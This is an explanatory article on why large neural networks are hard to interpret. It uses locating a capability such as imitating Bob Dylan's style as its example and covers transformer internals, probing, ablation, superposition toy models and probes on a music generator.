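# Why large neural networks are hard to interpret: locating a capability such as imitating a musician's style

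## What a network is made of, and what it means to locate a capability in it

A large language model produces text by predicting one word fragment at a time. It is a neural network, a system in which many simple units of arithmetic pass numbers to one another, and its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers set by an automatic process called training. If a user asks for a song in the manner of Bob Dylan about the closing of a steel mill, the model writes verses and a chorus within seconds. Researchers with access to the model can inspect every number used to produce the song, but they cannot point to the part of the network that does the imitating, and it is not clear that one exists. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how networks arrive at their outputs, have several methods of looking for such a part, and they use these methods to answer different questions.

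### The skills inside an imitation

The request calls for many skills. Fell and Sporleder (2014), in *Lyrics-based Analysis and Classification of Music*, classified songs by features of their lyrics: vocabulary, style, meaning, song structure and what they called orientation towards the world. An imitation of Dylan has to match him in most of these at once.

That last condition is less definite than it sounds, because a musician's style can change over a career. Garg (2025), in *On Bob Dylan*, used a language model to extract pairs of related concepts from the lyrics of Dylan's studio albums between 1962 and 2012. Roads, trains and other images of travel stay common throughout. Protest themes peak in the early to mid-1960s and then decline, while biblical themes rise around 1980. The share of links that the model labelled metaphorical rises from about 58.5 per cent in the 1960s to over 76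 per cent in the 2010s. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because a language model assigned the labels, but the phases match the familiar ones of Dylan's career. Anyone who searches a network for "Dylan's style" ought to specify which period they mean.

A musician's style also includes rhyme and metre. Tower Notes' *Highway 61 Revisited by Bob Dylan* gives the rhyme scheme of one stanza of "Like a Rolling Stone" as AAAABCCDDBEFGFHFIFJKKKLLL, and notes that "steal" has to fill the time of the three syllables of "everything". A language model can write the rhymes, but the stretched word exists only in the singing. A model that outputs audio must also produce harmony, a voice and instruments that suit the voice. *Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models can imitate particular artists on request. Evaluators score these musical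 skills separately. For the song generator in *DiffRhythm 2* (2025), ten listeners with professional music backgrounds rated musicality, vocals, accompaniment, and the harmony between vocals and accompaniment, while software measured the accuracy of the lyrics and the similarity of style. A song can score well on one measure and badly on another, so a researcher who reports that altering a network changed "the style" needs to say which measures changed.

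A capability here means something a network can reliably do when asked, which may be very different from what it usually does. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated over 1.1 million poems with 16 models. Counting only rhymes at most two lines apart, they found that each model used between 3,794 and 6,929 different rhyming words, and larger models tended to use more (a correlation of 0.765 with size). Yet the most common 1 per cent of rhyming pairs made up between 31 and 50 per cent of all occurrences, compared with about 12 per cent in a much smaller collection of published human poems. A stock rhyme is therefore weak evidence that a model can't produce a better one. Similarly, if removing part of a model changes the songs it typically writes, that part may affect what the model usually writes without determining what it is able to write.

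### Weights, activations and layers

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because anyone can download it. *A Full Description of an LLM*, an online supplement to a book that Nate Soares co-wrote, describes the model part by part.

The "405B" in Llama's name refers to its 405 billion parameters, or weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. After training, they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, and they change with every input. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model stores a list of 16,384 weights for each token, about 2.1 billion weights in all. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the model looks up 1,000 of these lists, which gives 16,384,000 activations before any further computation.

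The list at each position is the start of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Llama is a transformer, a design that stacks many layers of the same form (126 in this case). Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back to it. The stream is a shared channel that does no processing itself, and anything a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block.

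The attention block consists of attention heads, 128 per layer in Llama, which move information from one position to another. A head uses the stream to compute a short list of numbers called a query at the current position, and two more lists, a key and a value, at each position up to and including that one. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies to the current position. *A Full Description of an LLM* gives a small example in which the query is [−1, 1, −2], position A has the key [1, 2, −1] and position B has the key [−2, 1, 1]. Multiplying the query by each key entry by entry and adding the results gives a match of 3 for A and 1 for B. Raising 2 to those powers gives 8 and 2 (real models use a different base), so the head copies a mixture of 80 per cent of A's value and 20 per cent of B's. In a song, a head like this could copy information about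 the sound of an earlier line's ending to the position where a rhyme is needed.

The feed-forward block treats each position separately and contains the neurons, 53,248 per layer. In the simplest version, a neuron with incoming weights *w* takes the list *x* at its position and computes a single activation,

*a* = *f*(*w* · *x*),

where *w* · *x* is a weighted sum and *f* a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative results with zero. The block then adds *a* × *u* to the stream, *u* being the neuron's list of outgoing weights. Llama's neurons have a further set of incoming weights that acts as a gate, which brings each neuron to three lists of 16,384 weights. Multiplied out over 126 layers, that is 6.7 million neurons holding roughly 330 billion of the 405 billion weights.

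After the last layer, the network converts the list of numbers at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary code picks a token, usually a likely one, and appends it to the text, and the whole computation repeats for the next token. Llama uses nearly all of its weights for every token, whatever the text is about. Many newer models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their weights per token. Audio generators produce different output and are often trained on a different task, but they also consist of layers, weights and activations.

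### How the weights get their values

Training begins with random weights. The network assigns probabilities to the next token in a piece of text, and a separate algorithm checks them against the token that actually follows. If *p* is the probability that the network gave to the true token, the error, or loss, is *L* = −log *p*. The algorithm then replaces each weight *w* by

*w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*,

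a small step, with *η* setting its size, in the direction that would have made the true token more likely. In practice each step averages over many tokens. Llama's training text ran to 15.6 trillion of them.

Training corrects all the weights together, using the same loss. A line of Dylan's in the training text leads to corrections in the same weights as a recipe or a court judgment does. The procedure doesn't reserve any weights for songs or record why a weight changed. Engineers choose the number of layers, the form of the attention heads and the training text, among other things, but these choices determine the structure of the parts and not what each part will do. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company's researchers design the rules for training its models but not the particular behaviours that result.

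The same is true of the token dictionary. IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026), an introduction for lay readers, describes a hypothetical one built by hand, with a column for how animal-like a word is and another for how food-like. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model it discusses, has no such columns. Words for animals share a pattern spread across the 12,288 numbers that the model stores for each word. Training rewarded good predictions and gave no extra reward for a neatly organized dictionary.

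The number of parameters adds to the difficulty. The largest models have trillions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. Reading a trillion of them at one per second, without sleep, would take about 31,700 years. Soares took two minutes and four seconds to recite the first 32 of Llama's numbers for the word "right". He thinks reciting all 16,384 would take more than seventeen hours and teach him nothing about what the word means in the model.

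A weight makes no sense without the other weights, which makes a network harder to read than a telephone directory, where the list is also long but each line can be understood on its own. Elhage and colleagues give a precise reason for part of this. One could re-express the residual stream along different axes, adjust the weights that connect to it accordingly, and get a network with entirely different numbers and exactly the same behaviour, so the individual entries of the stream need not stand for anything.

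### Named routines and shared parts

*Phun-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle the sounds of Chinese, recounts that early poetry generators were largely hand-engineered. Neural generators instead learn from collections of real poems. This difference matters for locating a capability. In a hand-written generator, a programmer can write one routine to look up rhymes and another to count syllables, each with a name and a place in the code. Such a program is modular, so if the rhyme routine were deleted, it would still produce lines in good metre, but they would not rhyme.

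In a distributed organisation, many parts contribute to each job and each part contributes to many jobs. Deleting one neuron might then make the rhymes, the French and the arithmetic all very slightly worse, with no single effect large enough to justify naming the neuron after it. Ordinary language models look much more like this. According to OpenAI's account of its sparse models, each neuron in an ordinary model connects to thousands of others and most seem to perform many functions. This is partly because of superposition, the representation of more concepts than there are neurons. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* contrasts networks, which come with no specifications for their components, with cars, which engineers can assess and repair using such specifications.

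Networks can, however, contain small, separable mechanisms. In its sparse-circuits work, OpenAI trained small language models with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron kept only a few dozen connections. One task was to close a string of Python code with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. The researchers isolated a circuit with two neurons and one attention operation. The neurons register that a quotation mark has occurred and which kind it was, and the attention operation copies the kind to the end of the string. The circuit still did the task when the rest of the model was removed, and the model failed without those few connections. This is a very clean localization, but the conditions were favourable. Closing a quotation mark is far simpler than sounding like Dylan, and the conference paper on the same work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*,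 reports that keeping circuits legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge, while Llama has thousands of times as many.

### Four questions in one

How modular a given network is, then, is something to find out by experiment, and the experiments need a sharper question than "where does the imitation of Dylan reside?" That question can mean at least four things:

1. **Reading.** Where can an observer read the style from the activations?
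2. **Need.** Which parts does the behaviour need?
3. **Sufficiency.** Which parts are enough to bring the behaviour about when a researcher drives them, that is, imposes activations on them?
4. **Storage.** Which weights store it?

The four answers are roughly the same for a program with a rhyme routine, but they can all differ for a network. Suppose that weights in layer 10 associate the name "Dylan" with a style of writing, a head in layer 40 copies the resulting signal to the position where the next word is predicted, and two groups of neurons in layer 60 each turn the signal into suitable words. An observer could then detect the signal in the activations of every layer from layer 10 onwards. Removing the head would stop the imitation, although the head stores nothing about Dylan. Removing either group of neurons alone would change little, because the other group has the same effect. Yet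 artificially activating either group might make a song sound somewhat like Dylan even if the prompt didn't ask for his style.

The case is invented, but real networks have the same complications. To read a property of the input from the activations, researchers usually train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that probing is correlational and that claims about causes need interventions. A probe might find "Dylan" in a late layer merely because the prompt contained the name and no layer had cancelled its trace in the residual stream.

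Researchers usually test whether a network needs a part by ablation, which means switching the part off and seeing what the network can no longer do. Quanta Magazine reports that some models contain several independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing, and that in some experiments other components took over the work of a part that researchers had deactivated. A part can therefore contribute to every song when the network runs normally and still seem unnecessary when it is switched off. Ablation can also make a general part look specific to one style. Removing a part that supports all fluent English will ruin the Dylan song, even if that part has no particular role in imitating Dylan.

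Whether part of a network is sufficient for a behaviour depends on what the rest of the network is doing at the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, defines a circuit as a small set of connected internal variables whose values suffice "under specified interventions" to reproduce a behaviour, and the interventions are part of that definition. OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit passed a strict test of sufficiency, since it worked with everything else removed. Driving one part while the rest keeps running is a much weaker test. If the song then turns Dylanesque, the rest of the network has still supplied the grammar and most of the rhymes, and the part being driven may only select among skills located elsewhere.

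Storage is the hardest of the four to establish from activations, because a part can matter during a run by gathering or amplifying signals that began upstream. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, tried to separate these two roles for instruction-following. They took a base model and a version of it with additional training, and copied the weights of one head or neuron at a time from the trained version into the base model while keeping the input the same. They then measured how far this restored an internal state associated with instruction-following. The parts most likely to store the capability were in early layers, while heads in the middle layers collected and routed the signal and later parts turned it into a response. The method can detect only differences between the two versions, so it cannot locate whatever both already had, which may be most of a style such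 as Dylan's. A successful edit does not establish where something is stored either. Quanta Magazine reports that even with strong evidence that a concept is located in one part of a model, researchers can sometimes change what the model does with the concept by altering another part.

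## How one set of neurons holds more concepts than it has neurons

The difficulty of locating what a network stores predates language models. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) compared two ways for a network of simple units to represent things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit, so a network might have one unit for Dylan and another for Bach. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit is part of the patterns for many things.

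A pattern that isn't active doesn't exist anywhere in a distributed network. The network has only the weights that let it recreate the pattern, and every weight helps to recreate many patterns. Hinton and colleagues concluded that no one can point to the place where such a network keeps a particular memory. They also explained how the network can learn something new without losing what it learned before. The learning procedure changes many weights very slightly. These changes all favour the new pattern, so their effects add up. For an unrelated pattern, some changes help and others hinder, so their effects mostly cancel out.

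Sharing weights also helps a network generalize. If a network has similar patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas, then learning that chimpanzees like onions also makes it more likely to predict that gorillas do, without further training. Similarly, training on Dylan's early songs should make a model somewhat better at imitating Woody Guthrie, whom the young Dylan imitated. Because sharing is useful to the network, training is unlikely to remove it, even though it makes the ability to imitate Dylan hard to locate.

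A network may still have separate parts for different kinds of information. Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. They called this "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A music model could conceivably handle lyrics in one group of layers and the sound of instruments in another, with every artist's style using all the units in both.

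### Concepts as directions

A pattern of activity over *d* units is a list of *d* numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept that a network represents has a fixed direction in this space, and the activations are roughly the sum of the directions of whatever concepts are present:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + …

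Here *h* is the list of activations, *w*₁ is the direction of the first concept and *f*₁ is how strongly that concept is present. The best-known evidence comes from the lists of numbers that models store for words. Taking the list for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives approximately the list for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) also gives a theoretical reason to expect directions, which is that most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums. A neuron's weighted sum measures how far its inputs point in one direction, so the neuron can read a concept represented by that direction in a single step.

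Researchers call such a concept a feature, though they have not settled on a definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and wrote with one of them in mind, that a feature is a property a sufficiently large network would have a dedicated neuron for. This definition is hard to apply to a given network, because the neurons that would show whether a property is a feature belong to a larger network.

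A feature whose direction runs along a single neuron is easy to find because the neuron responds only to that feature. Many neurons in the early layers of one well-studied image classifier are like this, but Elhage and colleagues write that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Polysemantic neurons instead respond to several unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation of polysemantic neurons to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, which includes an example in its supplementary material. It traces the general possibility of such neurons to earlier work, including a 1981 paper by Hinton.

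Measuring how common polysemantic neurons are is harder. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes a test on GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. For each class of text in a dataset, the researchers picked the 30 per cent of neurons with the highest activations, then compared the lists. For IMDB, a set of film reviews classed as favourable or unfavourable, the two lists shared more than 60 per cent of their neurons, compared with 30 per cent expected by chance. But a neuron that responds to talk about films would appear in both lists without being polysemantic in the strict sense, so the figure probably overstates how much neurons mix unrelated concepts.

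### Three styles in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic neurons by superposition. An invented case with two neurons shows how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Suppose that the neurons can take negative values and that a network represents three styles by the following pairs of activations, with 0.87 standing for √3/2:

- Dylan: (1, 0)
- Bach: (−0.5, 0.87)
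- the saxophonist Charlie Parker: (−0.5, −0.87)

The three arrows point 120 degrees apart. To read how strongly a style is present, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that style's pair, adds the two products and replaces a negative sum with zero. When only Dylan's style is present, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0. The next layer can therefore read any of the three styles perfectly from only two neurons, as long as that style occurs by itself.

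| Situation | Activations | Dylan reads | Bach reads | Parker reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan alone | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dylan with Bach | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bach, second neuron deleted | (−0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Parker, second neuron deleted | (−0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Dylan, first neuron deleted | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bach, first neuron deleted | (0, 0.87) | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

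Readings become inaccurate when styles occur together. A request for Dylan in the manner of a Bach chorale gives each style only half its proper reading. If all three styles occur at equal strength, the activations cancel to (0, 0), as if no style were present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same triangle in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and point out that no method of reading the activations could tell these two cases apart.

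Deleting neurons also gives misleading results. Deleting the second neuron leaves Dylan's reading at 1 but makes Bach and Parker indistinguishable. Deleting the first reduces Dylan's reading to 0 and Bach's to three quarters of its original strength. The first neuron takes part in all three styles, and only the second distinguishes Bach from Parker. But a researcher who tested only Dylan songs would call the first the Dylan neuron and the second irrelevant to style.

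### What a small trained network does

The triangle is a hand-made arrangement, but training can produce it. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves, so that they knew exactly what there was to represent. Each input *x* is a list of *n* features. A feature is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

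*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of the weight matrix *W* is the direction of one feature. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ compares *h* with every direction in turn, *b* is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Reading therefore works as it does in the example of the three styles, apart from the constants. Training minimizes the loss

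*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²,

in which *I*ᵢ is the importance that the researchers assigned to feature *i*.

In one experiment, a network had five numbers to represent 20 features, each 30 per cent less important than the one before. When every feature was always present, the network kept the five most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, it began to represent more of them, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in more complicated arrangements. A version without the ReLU kept only five features, no matter how rare they were.

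The reason is easiest to see with two features and a single number to store them. Shi and colleagues work through a version in which each feature is independently on, with value 1, with probability *p*, and otherwise off. The network could store only the first feature and always output the second as off, for an average squared error of *p*. Or it could store the first as +1 and the second as −1, and decode positive numbers as the first and negative numbers as the second. This fails only when both are on and cancel, which happens with probability *p*² and gives a squared error of 1 on each feature, so the average is 2*p*². Storing both gives a lower error whenever *p* is below one half. If each feature occurs once in a hundred inputs, storing both gives an error of 0.0002, while storing only one gives 0.01, fifty times as much.

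This packing depends on the ReLU. When only one feature is present, the reading of the other is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so overlap in opposite directions causes no error. The constants *b* can subtract a little from every reading, so that the ReLU removes small positive overlaps too. Without the ReLU, the best linear reading of the packed pair explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A simple linear probe can therefore do poorly on a feature that a network represents quite accurately.

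The change from dropping a feature to packing it in with another is abrupt. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature, trained ten networks at each setting, and found sharp boundaries between three outcomes: the network dropped the second feature, packed it in with the first, or gave it the whole dimension. In their simplified theory, each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement switches where two curves cross. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a different toy model in terms of a budget, in which each feature gets between none and all of one dimension and the shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. By this measure, each style in the triangle of styles has two thirds of a dimension. The paper's diagram of outcomes shows the same main qualitative patterns as the diagram from Elhage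 and colleagues.

Which features share space depends on which ones occur together. The toy networks tended to place features at right angles if they often occurred together, and in opposite directions if they never did. If large models do the same, a neuron might respond to both organ fugues and tax law because the two rarely occur together, and the features combined in a Dylan song would interfere relatively little with one another.

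Toy networks can also compute with packed features. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. An exact solution takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features exactly. When the features were sparse enough, the networks handled more features than they had neurons, with some error. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Someone who labelled such a neuron from the inputs that activate it most would see a single concept and miss the rest.

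Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI repeated many of these experiments and obtained similar results, so the findings about toy models are solid. How far they apply to real networks is less certain. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real networks but suspect that the neat geometric arrangements are partly peculiar to their toy model.

### How many directions fit, and how many can be active

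A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles, but it has room for vastly more if they may deviate slightly. Two directions chosen at random have a dot product of about 1/√*d*, which is 0.009 for the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3. (For arrows of length 1 the dot product is also the cosine of the angle between them.)

To find out how many directions fit, choose *N* of them at random. The probability that a given pair has a cosine beyond ±*ε* is at most 2 exp(−*dε*²/2), and there are fewer than *N*²/2 pairs. Adding up the probabilities, a step known as a union bound, shows that the chance of even one bad pair is less than *N*² exp(−*dε*²/2). This is at most 1 as long as *N* is no larger than

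exp(*dε*²/4),

so some choice of that many directions must work. With *d* = 12,288 and *ε* = 0.1 the exponent is 30.72 and the formula gives about 2 × 10¹³, or twenty trillion directions.

The figure of twenty trillion depends heavily on how much overlap is permitted, so it is not a fixed property of a model of this size. For *ε* = 0.05, the formula guarantees only about 2,200 directions, fewer than the 12,288 perpendicular directions the space already has. More may fit, because the formula gives a minimum.

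Far fewer features can be active at once. Suppose that *k* features are active at full strength. An absent feature should read 0, but its direction overlaps slightly with each of the *k* others. If the overlaps have random signs, they partly cancel, leaving a typical false reading of about √(*k*/*d*), which is 0.09 for 100 active features. But across twenty trillion absent features, the largest false reading is nearly eight times the typical one. To keep every false reading below 0.5, *k* can't be much more than 50. This limit assumes that the overlaps are random. If ten active features each had a cosine of 0.1 with the same absent feature, that feature would read 1, as if it were fully present.

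A better method of reading features from the activations would help somewhat. In compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that deals with recovering sparse signals from few measurements, an algorithm can search for the smallest set of features that accounts for the activations. It can recover *k* active features out of *n* from a number of measurements roughly proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*). But a layer of a network can read features only with a weighted sum and a simple function. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that reads back every combination of *k* features needs a width that grows nearly as *k*². Elhage and colleagues add that if each feature occurs with a fixed frequency, a network that represents more features also has more of them active at a time. They estimate that the number of features a network can usefully hold then grows only in proportion to its width,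 although the multiple is larger for rarer features.

Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit on how many simple logical functions a network of fixed depth can compute. Under the result's assumptions, a layer of width *m* can compute at most on the order of *m*²/log *m* such functions, whereas the number of features it can store grows exponentially with *m*. The figure of twenty trillion is therefore not an estimate of how many skills or styles a model of GPT-3's width could have.

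Language seems to meet the sparsity condition. A song about the closing of a steel mill involves English, rhyme, industry and perhaps regret, but almost nothing else the model has learned. Elhage and colleagues note that language models even know about several of them, though their names presumably appear much less than once per million tokens. Dedicating a neuron to such a rare feature would be wasteful.

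### Evidence from full-sized models

Nobody knows in advance which features a real model has, so researchers can't directly count them and compare the total with the number of neurons. They have looked for indirect signs instead. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) connects superposition with the scaling laws of language models, which describe how loss falls regularly as models get larger.

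They used a toy model similar to the one above but controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that shrinks the weights, or makes them grow if its sign is reversed. When superposition was weak, the network represented only the most common features, and the loss came from the features it left out. How fast the loss fell with width then depended on how feature frequencies were distributed. When superposition was strong, the network represented all the features, and the loss came from their overlaps. A typical overlap is about 1/√*m* at width *m*, and the error is proportional to the square of the overlap, so the loss fell roughly as 1/*m* for a wide range of frequency distributions.

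Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that produces the final scores. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/*m*, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/*m* raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04.

Superposition is a serious but unestablished explanation for scaling. The result about overlaps is weaker evidence than it may seem, because 50,000 tokens can't avoid overlapping in a few thousand dimensions, and random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. The exponent of the loss is more informative, since it could have come out quite different. But Liu and colleagues mention two other theories that predict a loss proportional to 1/*m*, though under conditions they consider less relevant to language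 models. They also left out the loss from processing inside the layers, which they expect to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters. And they used tokens as a convenient stand-in for features, so their results aren't evidence about abstract concepts such as a style.

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the proposal from model size to the course of training. In the paper's baseline case, which has no superposition, the speed of learning depends on the statistics of the data. The paper treats superposition as a separate mechanism that changes how the loss falls over time.

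Other work suggests that superposition varies within a model. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarizes experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which early layers tended to represent many features in superposition, while middle layers included neurons dedicated to high-level features. Elhage and colleagues also predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, because they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation.

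Overlap affects the connections between features as well as their activations. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies what happens when someone tries to calculate how strongly a feature in one layer acts on a feature in the next. If the directions overlap, the calculation gives nonzero connections between unrelated features. An apparent link from "Dylan" to "tax law", for example, might be only a result of the overlap. Olah and colleagues have come to regard these false links as a central obstacle to getting from explaining a model's behaviour on one input to explaining the model as a whole.

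### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of room

Superposition implies that some neurons are polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two styles, Dylan at (0.71, 0.71) and Bach at (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both styles. Yet the two directions are at right angles, so the next layer can read both styles exactly, even when they occur together. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each style its own neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, notes that a network may represent features as combinations of neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between directions rather than by the behaviour of neurons. The distinction matters in practice because a suitable change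 of axes completely removes the kind of mixing in this example but can't remove overlap between directions.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance. A neuron's random starting weights may slightly favor two unrelated features. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that a constant fraction of these collisions can produce polysemantic neurons, even when neurons outnumber features.

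The two explanations suggest different remedies. A wider network should have cleaner neurons if crowding causes the mixing, but not if chance collisions cause it, in which case a different initialization or training method might help. Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer, in a comment published with the toy-model paper, report a way to initialize and train their toy models so that each neuron represents a single feature, apparently without loss of performance in some cases. So good performance doesn't always require mixed neurons, at least in toy models. Both causes could easily operate in the same language model, and inspecting one neuron would not reveal which had made it polysemantic.

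### Concepts that are not single directions

All the arithmetic above assumes that a concept is a direction, which could be wrong in at least two ways. One is that a concept may need several dimensions at once. For example, the twelve major keys, arranged by fifths, form a circle that runs from C through G and D and eventually back to C. A network could represent a song's key as a position on a circle, which takes two dimensions, and neither dimension would have a musical meaning by itself. No single direction would stand for "key", and a list of twelve separate directions would not show which keys are neighbours.

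A network could also pack two quantities into one number with a nonlinear code. Elhage and colleagues give an example for two numbers *x* and *y* between 0 and 1. Choose a whole number *Z*, round *Zx* down to a whole number, add *y* and divide by *Z*. With *Z* = 10, *x* = 0.37 and *y* = 0.62, the result is 3.62/10 = 0.362. The first digit gives *x* to within a tenth, and the remaining digits give *y* exactly. Networks can only approximate the sudden jumps of rounding with steep slopes, but even a rough version preserved more information than any linear scheme the researchers compared it with. Still, they doubt that large models use such codes widely, because computing with numbers in this form would be complicated.

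The linear hypothesis has passed at least one real test. Researchers trained a transformer on move sequences from the board game Othello and found that a nonlinear probe could read the state of the board from its activations but linear probes could not, which looked like a counterexample. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the toy-model paper, predicted that the model did represent the board linearly, but with different features from those the probes were trained to find. Neel Nanda, who had independently reached the same conclusion, found them. The model plays both sides, and it represents each occupied square as "mine" or "the opponent's" rather than as black or white. A linear probe worked with those labels, and changing the activations along the directions it found led the model to play legal moves for the altered board.

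The prediction's success is impressive because it went against the evidence available at the time. But the hypothesis is hard to refute, since its defenders can always explain a failure by proposing other features. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. The same uncertainty affects the search for a musician's style. If researchers find no direction for "Dylan" in a model, the model may represent the style nonlinearly, or it may instead have separate directions for a nasal voice, long verses and biblical images.

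## Reading an artist's identity from a music model's activations

If a network represents an artist by a direction, researchers can find it by training a probe on activations labelled with artists' names. They then check whether the probe predicts the right artist for new songs. Vohra and colleagues did this with ACE-Step 1.5, an open model that turns lyrics into songs. They gave the model the lyrics of real songs without the artist's name and probed it at successive stages, from the words to the finished audio. To their knowledge, they were the first to study how a music generator represents artists internally.

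### How a linear probe works

ACE-Step's lyric encoder, an eight-layer transformer, turns each lyric token into a list of 2,048 numbers. Its generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a song remains. The generator takes in the lyrics through cross-attention, in which the queries come from the audio and the keys and values come from the lyrics.

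Probing one place in the model, such as the encoder's output, takes four steps:

1. Run the model on each song's lyrics and record the activations. A lyric of *T* tokens gives *T* lists, *h*₁ to *h*_T.
2. Average the lists over the tokens, *a* = (*h*₁ + … + *h*_T)/*T*, so that every song has a single list of 2,048 numbers, however long its lyrics are.
3. Fit a classifier that computes a score for each artist, *s* = *Wa* + *b*, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, *p*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ)/Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ). Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the true artist more probable and leaves the music model's own weights alone.
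4. Test the classifier on songs left out of the fitting. Its accuracy is the share of these songs for which the true artist gets the highest probability.

For example, if the scores for three artists are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the probe predicts the first artist.

The fourth step, testing the probe on held-out songs, is essential. Vohra and colleagues divided 2,000 songs into five parts, fitting the probe on four and testing it on the fifth, in rotation. Each fit therefore used 1,600 songs, fewer than the 2,048 numbers describing each song. With so few examples in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training songs perfectly, even if the artist labels are random, so only accuracy on held-out songs can show whether the activations contain information about the artist.

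### What else a probe can pick up

A probe can also do well on held-out examples for the wrong reason, such as memorization. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. They probed an early language model called ELMo for parts of speech. For the control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so the probe had to memorize words to succeed. A linear probe got 97.2 per cent right on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control. A probe with an extra layer of neurons got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two tasks a probe's selectivity. The linear probe's gap was much larger, so its accuracy on the real task is better evidence of what ELMo encodes.

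*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why a probe's ability to memorize should count against it. On this view, if a linear probe does worse on one model than on another, the information may only be less accessible in the first model, and a more powerful probe might still extract it. A powerful probe is better for finding out whether information is present at all, but a linear probe seems more relevant to whether the next layer could easily use it, because a neuron, like a linear probe, starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs.

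A control has to match the shortcut that concerns the researcher. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have scored well just by detecting an internal state's position in the chain of reasoning. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and checked that probes trained on the real labels beat probes trained on the shuffled ones. For artists, one could shuffle the names among songs of the same genre. A probe trained on those labels could beat chance only by recognizing the genre.

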